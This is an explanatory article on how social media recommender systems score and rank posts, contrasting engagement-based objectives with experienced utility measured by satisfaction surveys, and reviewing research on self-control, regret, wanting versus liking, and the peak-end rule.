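# Experienced Utility and Satisfaction Surveys as Objectives for Recommender Systems

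## What recommenders optimize, and two meanings of utility

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or articles for a particular person. Recommender systems run the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. Most of them rank items by predicting whether the person will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Several platforms now also train their ranking models on short surveys in which people say whether a video satisfied them or whether a post was worth their time. The case for using these surveys rests on a distinction between decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels to that person.

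### How a feed is built

According to Facebook (2021), when someone opens the app, the News Feed system first collects the posts that friends, groups and Pages have shared with them since their last login, plus older posts they never reached. These averaged more than 1,000 per person per day. A lightweight model narrows them to about 500. Larger neural networks then estimate the probability of each action the person might take on each remaining post. A formula combines those estimates into one score per post, and the system sorts the posts by score. A final pass adjusts the order for variety, so that the feed does not show several videos in a row.

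The outline has hardly changed since. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, has the same steps and the same figure of about 500 posts. The predictions it lists include how likely a person is to scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or follow a link out of Facebook (and how long the person will then stay away). The code that X updated in May 2026 for its For You feed works in much the same way. It gathers posts from accounts the person follows and from a search across the rest of the site, and a single large model then estimates the probabilities of fifteen actions. Four of these are signs of displeasure, such as blocking the author or reporting the post.

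The formula that produces the score is the value formula. It is usually a weighted sum, for instance:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × expected watch time

P(like) is the predicted probability that this person will like this post, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights that the company chooses. Weights can be negative. On X, for example, a high predicted chance of a block, mute or report lowers a post's ranking. Facebook gave a practical argument for the linear form. If a person almost never comments, the predicted probability of a comment is close to zero for every post, so predicted comments have almost no effect on that person's ranking, without any special rule.

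Suppose a recommender must choose which of two posts to put at the top of a feed, a friend's short video of a morning run or a long cooking tutorial. The numbers below are invented. The weights on likes and comments stay at 1 and 5, and only the weight on a minute of watching changes.

| | Running video | Cooking tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| P(comment) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Expected watch time, in minutes | 0.2 | 1.5 |
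| Score with w₃ = 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Score with w₃ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The friend's video ranks first when the weight on watch time, w₃, is low, and the tutorial ranks first once w₃ passes roughly 0.27. The person, the posts and the predictions are the same in both rows, which differ only in how many likes the company treats a minute of watch time as worth.

Weights in deployed systems can differ widely. When Twitter (now X) released part of its ranking code in 2023, the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found a set of weights in an accompanying file. According to *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much. One expected reply therefore counted as much as 54 expected likes.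 The overview that X published with its 2026 code gives the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

### Engagement, retention and what actions reveal

Most terms in such formulas are forms of engagement, meaning any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. Retention is whether and how often people come back to the platform, which companies track with counts such as daily active users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It distinguishes the goals of a whole company from the quantities inside its ranking function. Retention is typically a company goal. A model can't easily predict how a single post will affect retention, so the ranking function uses predicted engagement, and the company hopes that engagement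 will lead to retention.

Optimizing for engagement does, to a considerable extent, keep users coming back. Several platforms at the workshop keep a group of users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and these users spend less time on the platform and return less often. In experiments in 2020, switching users to a semi-chronological feed cut time spent over the next three months by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of optimizing for engagement, because the ordinary feed also contains quality filters and many other terms, whose effects the experiments cannot separate from those of the engagement predictions. Retention also depends on which kind of engagement a company optimizes. When YouTube moved in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mixture of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first, and retention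 later rose.

Companies have commercial reasons to rank by engagement. *Better Feeds*, by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), points out that advertising businesses sell this week's or this quarter's clicks and views, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. But ranking by engagement may also serve users. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, argued that someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people spend more time on things that matter to them.

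That defence treats an action as evidence of a preference. Facebook's 2021 account does so openly, counting a click on the like button as an observable signal that a post has value for the person who clicked. Economists call this revealed preference, the inference that a person who chooses one option over another prefers it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work and cautions that people can choose only among the options open to them. This caution matters for feeds because the recommender system picks those options, and people's choices among them are then supposed to justify its ranking.

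Even with a perfect menu, a platform could still misread what its users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away. A well-meaning host who treats behaviour as preference makes things worse. They argue that a platform can do the same even without a profit motive.

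### Decision utility and experienced utility

The party guest's trouble reflects an older distinction in economics between two meanings of utility. For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility meant pleasure and pain. Economists kept that meaning through the nineteenth century, then gradually came to define the utility of an outcome as the weight it has in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, summarizes the resulting tradition, which holds that market choices are enough to measure both what consumers prefer and how well off they are.

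Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, revived Bentham's meaning of utility, which they named experienced utility, and named the modern notion decision utility. They rejected two standard arguments for ignoring experience. The first is that nobody can observe or measure a private feeling. The second is that nobody needs to, because rational people who care about their experience will already choose what feels best. To counter the second, they described a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

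People with normal memory can end up in a similar position. Someone might pick up their phone at eleven at night to answer a message and then watch short videos for an hour. They could have stopped after each clip but kept going, so the log records about sixty choices to watch the next video. The hour was a success by the standard of decision utility. But the person was half bored for much of it, went to bed late and later wished they had stopped after ten minutes. A ranking model that learns from the log will recommend more of the same kind of videos.

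Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, collected evidence on sessions of this kind. For a week, 21 people rated their regret on a seven-point scale shortly after using a social media app, for a total of 1,445 sessions. Session length correlated only weakly with regret (0.20). The gap between the time people felt they had spent and the time they had meant to spend correlated more strongly (0.48), and including it in a statistical model halved the estimated effect of length. About four fifths of the variation in regret was between different sessions of the same person. This is encouraging for efforts to reduce regret through ranking, because a feed can change what happens in a session more easily than it can change its users' temperaments.

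The sample was small and consisted mostly of undergraduates screened for daily social media use. Participants rated the gap and the regret in the same short questionnaire, so a bad mood could have raised both. Half of the sessions lasted less than 90 seconds, so regretted hour-long sessions did occur in these data but were uncommon.

Regret is a later judgement that something else would have been better, so a person can enjoy every clip and still regret spending the evening that way. Kahneman and colleagues' scheme allows for this because it distinguishes the feeling of a moment (instant utility), the sum of an episode's moments (total utility), and the later evaluation of the episode (remembered utility).

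They also wrote that their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant standard for the outcomes in question. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) considers when that judgment would be justified. Even if psychologists show that people's choices and feelings diverge, it does not follow that a platform should prioritize the feelings.

### Surveys and controls

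A platform has to ask users to find out how something felt, and an item-level survey is a question about one specific post or video, usually shown in the feed itself. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe the survey at Kuaishou, which they base explicitly on the theory of experienced utility. They treat clicks and watch time only as proxies for satisfaction. The app places a one-tap satisfaction question under a video while it plays, once the viewer has seen at least seven seconds or half of it. Other item-level surveys measure stated preferences. When a platform asks whether someone would like more posts like this one, the answer is a preference about the future feed, and it may differ from a report of how this post felt.

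A user-level survey covers a person's session, the platform as a whole, or the person's life. Meta, for example, has asked people whether they encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation during the past seven days. The answers can reflect experiences that no single post accounts for. Because they are not tied to individual posts, they do not fit directly into a value formula, which needs a separate number for every candidate. Platforms use them mainly to compare versions of the ranking system.

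User controls look similar to surveys on the screen, but they let a person give the system an instruction, such as "hide", "snooze" or "show less". On Facebook, clicking "Show less" temporarily lowers the score of that post and others like it. Controls are always available, whereas a platform typically shows a survey on a random sample of views. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms no more than a few percent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. Defaults therefore matter a great deal. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35 percent left them hidden when hiding was the default. Controls also overlap with engagement signals, because Meta predicts how likely a person is to click "Show more" and uses that prediction in ranking.

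### What a survey-based objective requires

Platforms can use surveys in ranking in two ways. The more modest way, described in Facebook's 2021 account, is to ask people which kinds of interaction they find meaningful and adjust the weights on likes, comments and shares to match. The more ambitious way is to train a satisfaction model, which predicts a person's answer to an item-level survey, and add its output to the value formula as another term, w₄ × P(satisfied). The model is necessary because answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5 percent of video views, and fewer than 2 percent of those questions get a click, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

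That one extra term depends on a series of decisions:

1. Whether reported experience should set the target at all, where it conflicts with what people choose.
2. Which experience to measure: the moment, the memory of it, or the whole session.
3. How to word the question, and how to check that the answers measure what the platform wanted to know.
4. Whom to ask, and how to correct for the great majority who do not answer.
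5. How to compare one person's "satisfied" with another's, or with the same person's a year later.
6. How to predict the answers of people who never saw the question.
7. How much weight the prediction should have against likes and watch time, and how to notice when creators, or the ranking system itself, have learned to raise the score without pleasing anyone.
8. How to test whether users end up better off.
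9. Whether a company that ranks by predicted satisfaction against its users' own clicks is acting paternalistically.

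## Deciding whether clicks or reported experience should set the target

A platform already records what its users click and how long they watch, so asking them how they felt is worth the trouble only if those signals are a poor guide to what users themselves consider good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues used a formal model, based on their story of a well-meaning party host, to work out when a platform that cares only about its users' welfare would still harm them by maximizing engagement.

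### A model with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who watches a stream of items and has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and knows what the user wants from it. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare, which is a value judgement built into the model.

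Four quantities describe a feed and its user:

- The value, v, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while that self is still interested.
- The span, q, is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another.
- The moreishness, p, is the probability that an item sets off the impulsive self.
- The outside option, W, is what the person would have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.

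A session has two phases. At first the person wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough and gets nothing more from the feed, but the person can't leave until an item fails to set off the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

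expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the reflective self foresees this and never opens the app, so both quantities are zero.

Higher span and higher moreishness both lengthen the session, but higher moreishness also makes the user worse off. The table shows invented feeds, with W set to 1 and results rounded.

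| Feed | v | q | p | Videos per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Padded videos | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Strong pull | 3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Stronger pull | 3 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Excessive pull | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these feeds double the session from five videos to ten. A platform that tested them by session length would rate all three equally successful, although one doubles the user's welfare and two halve it. If the platform keeps increasing the pull, welfare falls to zero when sessions reach 15 videos, and any further increase makes the person quit. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

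They proved more generally that whenever the feed that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best available feed, it is either more moreish, or it has a longer span and less valuable items. The second case can occur even if the user has no impulsive self. The padded feed in the table is an example, as is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

Moreishness can raise welfare if more moreish videos are also more enjoyable. For example, if q is 0.8 and v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, welfare climbs from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55 before it falls. And if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximizing engagement is close to the best a platform can do. If p never exceeds 0.1 and v stays within 0.1 of 3, a user whose best feed gives sessions of five videos loses at most about 1.3 units of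 welfare out of roughly 10.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) applies a similar idea to which item people pick, instead of how long they stay. In its model, each item has enrichment, its real worth to the person, and temptation, its immediate appeal. People both choose and rate items by a weighted average of the two, but they give enrichment more weight when rating, because rating usually involves more reflection than choosing.

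Suppose a documentary scores 9 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a reality show scores 3 and 8. Someone who gives enrichment 30 percent of the weight when choosing, and the rest to temptation, will watch the show (6.5 against 4.1). If the same person gives enrichment 70 percent when rating, the documentary gets the higher rating (6.9 against 4.5). But if they give it 40 percent when rating, the show still gets the higher rating, and a survey would repeat the mistake in the clicks. Ratings can correct choices only if people give enrichment a good deal more weight when rating than when choosing.

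### Forecasting, wanting and liking

Both models assume that people often choose things they will not value, perhaps partly because they misjudge what they will enjoy. Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people to predict how their liking for plain yogurt or a short piece of music would change over a week, and then gave it to them every day. The most common prediction was that they would like it less, even when they came to like it more. Individuals' predictions had little or no correlation with how their liking changed. But tastes were fairly stable overall, so a prediction of no change would often have been about right.

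Kahneman and Thaler (2006) reviewed this and later research in *Anomalies* and concluded that people do not reliably forecast their own enjoyment. They list four areas in which errors occur. Two of them, flawed memories of past experiences and failure to foresee how one will adapt to new circumstances, concern longer stretches of life than a video. The other two apply readily to a feed. People choose in one emotional state and experience the result in another, as when someone saves a lecture in an ambitious mood and opens it when tired. The moment of choice can also draw attention to something that stops mattering afterwards, such as a striking thumbnail.

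*Predicting Future Feelings* acknowledges that the great majority of people's predictions about their feelings are reasonably accurate. People know, for instance, that losing their job will make them feel bad. A short-video feed requires little forecasting, because the clip is already playing and the viewer can swipe it away after two seconds. Forecasting matters more when someone starts a three-hour film or opens the app late at night. A survey question about whether someone would like more posts of a certain kind also requires a forecast, of the sort that Kahneman and Snell's participants got wrong.

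People can also correctly predict that they won't enjoy using their phone and still reach for it. In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure, but studies of food reward in rats led to a change of view, as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, but they do not reliably show more signs of pleasure. Berridge and colleagues call the motivation "wanting" and the pleasure "liking".

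The distinction between wanting and liking explains addiction better than the idea that dopamine is pleasure. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine were pleasure, addicts would enjoy their drug more and might need less of it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that this is not what happens. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes experiments in which blocking people's dopamine receptors made them want less of a food or drug but did not change how much they said they liked it.

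It is uncertain how far this applies to phones. The same review treats such splits between wanting and liking as departures from the norm, often caused by drugs or artificial stimulation of the brain. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* likewise holds that people generally want things in proportion to how much they like them, with addiction as the main exception. The experiments involved food and drugs rather than feeds. They make it credible that someone could keep scrolling without enjoying it, but they don't show how common that is.

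### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much social media use comes from poor self-control, meaning that people use it more today than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment ran for about three months and had two independently randomized treatments.

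To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for their own apps. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases participants could not override them immediately. Although participants were not paid to use the feature, 78 percent set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use among those offered the feature fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks.

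In the study's best-known estimate, Allcott and colleagues found that without self-control problems people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, a drop of 31 percent. This estimate is larger than the 22 minutes because it comes from an economic model that adds the effect of habit, since using the apps less today also weakens the urge to use them tomorrow. The model depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade. The researchers also assumed that the limits removed the self-control problem completely. If the limits removed only part of it, the true figure is higher.

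Other features of the study could have pushed the estimate up. The surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and a settings menu without that guidance would probably have had less effect. The participants were also volunteers, and people who agree to install a screen-time app may be unusually keen to cut down. Reweighting the sample to resemble the national population raised the estimate, but demographic weights cannot correct for such a difference in motivation.

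Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, returned to the experiment and reported that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The paper estimated the welfare loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of what consumers gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off for having it.

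Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) later surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about shopping and video apps in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*. Respondents often described continuing with an item after realizing that they did not want it, and complained of wasted time. Their answers suggest that unwanted use exists, but the figure of 31 percent still rests on one experiment. That experiment predates much of the growth of short video, so the share today could be quite different.

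The effects on how people felt were small. Payment raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. Neither treatment had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Experiments in which people deactivated their accounts found similar effects of 0.09 standard deviations after four weeks without Facebook, and about 0.05 in a 2025 study of five further weeks without Facebook or Instagram. Members of the same team also ran these studies.

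The evidence that people use platforms more than they plan to is stronger than the evidence that the extra use makes them feel bad. This is a reason to ask people for a considered judgement of their use, rather than only how they feel. The experiment measured minutes per day, so it cannot identify which posts a platform should have ranked lower.

### The case for trusting behaviour

The best evidence here against taking choices at face value came from other choices. More than half of the participants in the 2020 experiment said they used their phones too much, which a sceptic could dismiss as something people always say. It is harder to dismiss that participants gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the time limits for three more weeks. Survey respondents give up no money when they answer, so they can answer as the person they would like to be. A co-author of *Recommendation and Temptation*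 once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. A recommender that had asked about the film would have received a sincere answer and used a slot on a film that went unwatched.

People also act on aims they would not report. Someone thinking about a divorce may watch several videos on custody law and ignore every survey question below them. Someone else may follow a war closely, find all the coverage distressing, and still consider the time well spent. A platform that ranked by reported pleasure would show that person less war coverage.

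Kleinberg and colleagues expect surveys to remain far more expensive and rarer than behavioural data. At Kuaishou's response rate, a video with 5,000 views will most likely have no survey answers, but the platform has a watch time for every view. Even a system that aims at satisfaction therefore has to rely mostly on behavioural data.

The argument that people want what they spend money or time on is much weaker for the choices that make up most logs. Renting a film takes money and an evening. When the next clip starts by itself, watching it takes a few seconds and no decision, while stopping it takes effort. Kleinberg and colleagues treat autoplay as an increase in moreishness for this reason. Searches, purchases and autoplayed clips all count as engagement, but a clip that played because nobody stopped it is poor evidence of what anyone wanted.

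### Inferring satisfaction from return visits

A platform could accept all this and still ask nobody anything, if some other behaviour reflected people's considered judgement. Coming back is an obvious candidate, because a person who has been away for a week is no longer under the pull of the last clip. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, three of whom worked with the lead author at Meta, developed this into a method. They assume that every visit temporarily raises the rate at which a person returns, for two separate reasons. One is impulse and the other is the usefulness of what the person saw. If s is the time since a past visit, then

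rate of return = μ + sum over past visits of [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the person's base rate of visiting. A past visit sets off α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. α₁ depends on how well the items in that past session matched the person's impulsive tastes, and α₂ on how well they matched the person's considered tastes. β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade, and the central assumption is that the impulsive effect fades faster. In most of the simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. If time were measured in days, half of the impulsive effect would be gone after about four hours and half of the useful effect after about 17. The method infers the two sets of tastes from the timing of visits, then ranks items by the considered tastes alone.

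Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, enough data will separate the two sets of tastes. They tested the method only on simulated users whose behavior followed the model. It recovered the considered tastes well, and when the two sets of tastes conflicted, ranking by the considered ones gave up to about twice the utility of ranking by engagement. The method could not tell the tastes apart when the two effects faded at the same speed. The test that varied these speeds used about a million sessions for a single user, which would take 280 years to collect at ten sessions a day. A platform would have to pool data from many similar people, an option the researchers suggest.

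Several of the assumptions are doubtful for real feeds. The proof requires that what a person sees does not depend on when they visited before, but what Facebook shows depends partly on when the person last logged in. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people return regardless of their experience. This is a concern because a three-week cut in use in the payments experiment was still lowering use six weeks later, which suggests that habits can last for weeks. Some of these habits may be good, but a method that treats every lasting effect as usefulness will also count the bad ones.

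Opening an app isn't always a considered decision, either. More than 70 percent of the participants in that experiment said they often or always checked their phone immediately on waking. Zou and colleagues add that people may return out of compulsion or because they have no alternative. In their field test on a video platform, they stopped treating unwanted viewing as a sign of interest, and the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67 percent. The result suggests that a platform can find some dissatisfaction in its logs without a survey, although impulse could also explain why people return the next day.

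Agarwal and colleagues claim only that return visits should, on average, be a better guide than engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues propose a simpler use of the same idea, tracking both the number of visitors and the length of their visits. If visits get longer while fewer people come, the feed has probably become more moreish.

### When asking adds information

A platform can use a small survey to find out whether it needs a large one. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction. If they do, the platform can keep using its plentiful behavioural data. They also suggest asking people to rate whole sessions and comparing the ratings with session length. For the feed in the table with p = 0.9, expected welfare is about 3.3 for a session of five videos, 3.7 for ten, 0.7 for twenty and −14 for forty. Ratings that rise and then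 fall as sessions get longer indicate content that is valuable but hard to stop watching.

Another check is to ask people how long they had meant to stay. If they meant to watch five videos and watched nine, the four extra videos imply a p of 0.8. But minimizing the gap between intended and actual viewing would be a mistake, because the gap is smallest when nobody visits.

Asking people about individual items helps most when continuing takes less effort than stopping, and when some items hold attention more than their value warrants. People might spend as long on celebrity gossip as on science videos but feel differently about the time spent. Anwar and colleagues cite an audit of Twitter's algorithm in which people were less satisfied with the political tweets that engagement ranking chose for them. Asking also helps when people can judge an item's value only afterwards, as with a repair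 tutorial that turns out not to work.

Reported experience adds little where people have already chosen deliberately and spent some money or effort, or where the items are similar in value and none strongly tempts people to keep consuming. The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou's one-tap question appears while the video is still playing, so the answer may come from the same impulse that keeps the person watching.

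A platform would also need to know about things other than the content it shows. Anwar and colleagues describe a student who watches videos to put off studying for an important exam. The student might truthfully rate every video as satisfying, but the best recommendation would be a dull video or none, and no question about the videos would reveal that.

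## Deciding which experience to measure: moments, memories or whole sessions

A person can enjoy every clip and still regret the evening, so a platform that asks about experience has to choose how much of it a question should cover. The 1997 theory of Kahneman and colleagues distinguishes three measures: the feeling of a single moment (instant utility), the sum of an episode's moments (total utility) and the person's later evaluation of the episode (remembered utility). People can report instant and remembered utility directly. Researchers calculate total utility from a record of moments, and it is the theory's standard for how good the episode was.

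### Why a better session can leave a worse memory

Suppose someone rates each minute of a session from −10 to +10, where 0 means neither pleasant nor unpleasant. One session lasts ten minutes, all rated +6. Another starts with the same ten minutes and continues for five more at +2. The ratings add up to 60 and 70, so the longer session is better by total utility, because the extra minutes were still pleasant, though less so than the first ten.

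When people look back on an episode, they tend instead to rate it close to the average of its most intense moment and its last one, a pattern called the peak-end rule. By this rule, the short session gets a 6 and the extended one a 4.

| Session | Minutes | Total utility | Average per minute | Peak-end memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Extended | 15 | 70 | 4.7 | 4 |
| Extended, plus a last minute at +6 | 16 | 76 | 4.8 | 6 |

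A platform that aimed at total utility would offer the five extra minutes. A platform that aimed at remembered utility would rather the person left after ten, or would try to finish with a strong clip. One good minute at the end raises the memory from 4 to 6 but adds only 6 points to a total of 70. (A feed has no scheduled end, so the platform would have to guess which clip will be the last.)

### When moments can be added up

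Kahneman and colleagues worked out the conditions for adding minutes together in this way. The readings must come from a scale that keeps its meaning, so that +2 on a Monday night stands for the same feeling as +2 on a Saturday morning. They concede that this probably fails for radically different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. Two sessions on the same app in the same week are much easier to compare. Adding up different people's answers also requires assuming that one person's +2 matches another's.

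The scale also needs a real zero, because time spent at zero must leave the total unchanged. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people can recognize a neutral feeling, much as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. If a platform misplaced zero and recorded every minute three points too low, the short session would total 30 and the extended one 25, reversing their order although nobody's experience had changed. A rating from one star to five has no marked neutral point, so a platform cannot tell from three-star answers whether more of the same would make an evening better or worse.

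Finally, order and timing must make no difference. A session that falls from +6 to +2 has to count the same as one that rises from +2 to +6, and a pleasant minute last year has to count the same as one today. This is reasonable only if each reading already reflects the effects of earlier moments. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a strenuous walk and a book for the afternoon. The better choice depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. The walk therefore has no fixed value, but a researcher can still record how each minute of it felt after the tennis and add up the readings.

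This last condition is a problem for recommenders. The fifth cooking video in a row may be worth +1 to someone who would have rated the first one +5. The theory can handle that if someone measures the feeling each time. But a value formula scores each candidate on its own, as if a video had the same value wherever it appeared. Facebook's final pass for variety corrects for this only roughly.

In mathematical terms, let u(t) be instant utility at time t and T the length of the episode. If, in addition, improving a moment never lowers the total, Kahneman and colleagues proved that total utility ranks episodes by

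∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a function that never decreases and equals zero at the neutral point. The function v allows for readings that give only an order, so that +6 is better than +3 but not necessarily twice as good. If equal steps on the scale stand for equal differences in feeling, v drops out and the total is simply the area under the curve of u.

The extended session in the table is better than the short one on either kind of scale, because every minute it adds is above zero. It is harder to compare ten minutes at +6, which total 60, with twenty-five minutes at +3, which total 75. The longer session is better only if a minute at +6 is worth less than two and a half minutes at +3. A platform that has to choose between short, intense sessions and long, mild ones therefore needs the more demanding kind of scale.

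### What people remember of an episode

In the early experiment that most resembles a feed, participants watched sixteen plotless film clips, half of them pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half unpleasant (such as an amputation). Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. Participants moved a sliding knob to show how they felt while watching, then rated each clip as a whole. The average of the peak and final knob readings correlated at 0.77 with the overall ratings of pleasant clips and at 0.69 with those of unpleasant ones. After the researchers controlled for that average, length had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.06 and −0.02), a pattern psychologists call duration neglect.

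Patients showed the same pattern during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The examinations varied widely in length, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13 minutes. Yet remembered pain had a correlation of 0.03 with length, compared with 0.67 with the peak-end average.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether a gentler ending would change how patients remembered the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard examination or to a modified one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the modified group and 2.5 in the standard group. The modified group later rated the discomfort of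 the whole examination at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the standard group.

Over a median follow-up of about five years, 53 percent of the modified group and 48 percent of the standard group came back for another colonoscopy. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings. The trial is therefore good evidence that endings affect memory but weaker evidence that they affect later behavior.

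In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students complete two cold-water trials. In the short trial, the students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half did the short trial first. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it included all the pain of the short trial and more. In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

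The choice depended on whether the ending felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only five of the other 11. Most students could say which trial had lasted longer, but they did not use that knowledge when choosing. In unpublished experiments mentioned in the 1997 paper, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always picked the short one. Duration neglect therefore seems to be a failure of attention, and a question that draws attention to length may reduce it.

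Later research supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports the special role of peaks and endings. In the colonoscopy trial, patients' memory of the pain correlated more strongly with its average (0.56) than with its peak (0.44) or its final minutes (0.33). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations. The average of the whole experience correlated about as strongly, and duration had essentially no effect. *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how people remembered a tiring mental task, while the real-time total did not. For a feed, it may not matter much which rule is right, because the average and the peak-end score both put the short session ahead of the extended one in the table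 above.

Evidence from everyday life is mixed. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) compared people's momentary reports with their later judgements of the same period. Peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on the later judgements, but how much depended on how the researchers phrased the question. A study of whole days in three national samples, described in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, found that the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they evaluated the day, and that they largely ignored how it ended. The same article reports evidence that the influence of peaks and endings fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event.

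Kahneman and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments involved short episodes in which people were passive, and that none combined pleasant and unpleasant moments. A session on a feed can include a joke right after a war report. The peak-end formula may not predict how someone remembers such a session, though it seems safe to expect that they will give its length too little weight.

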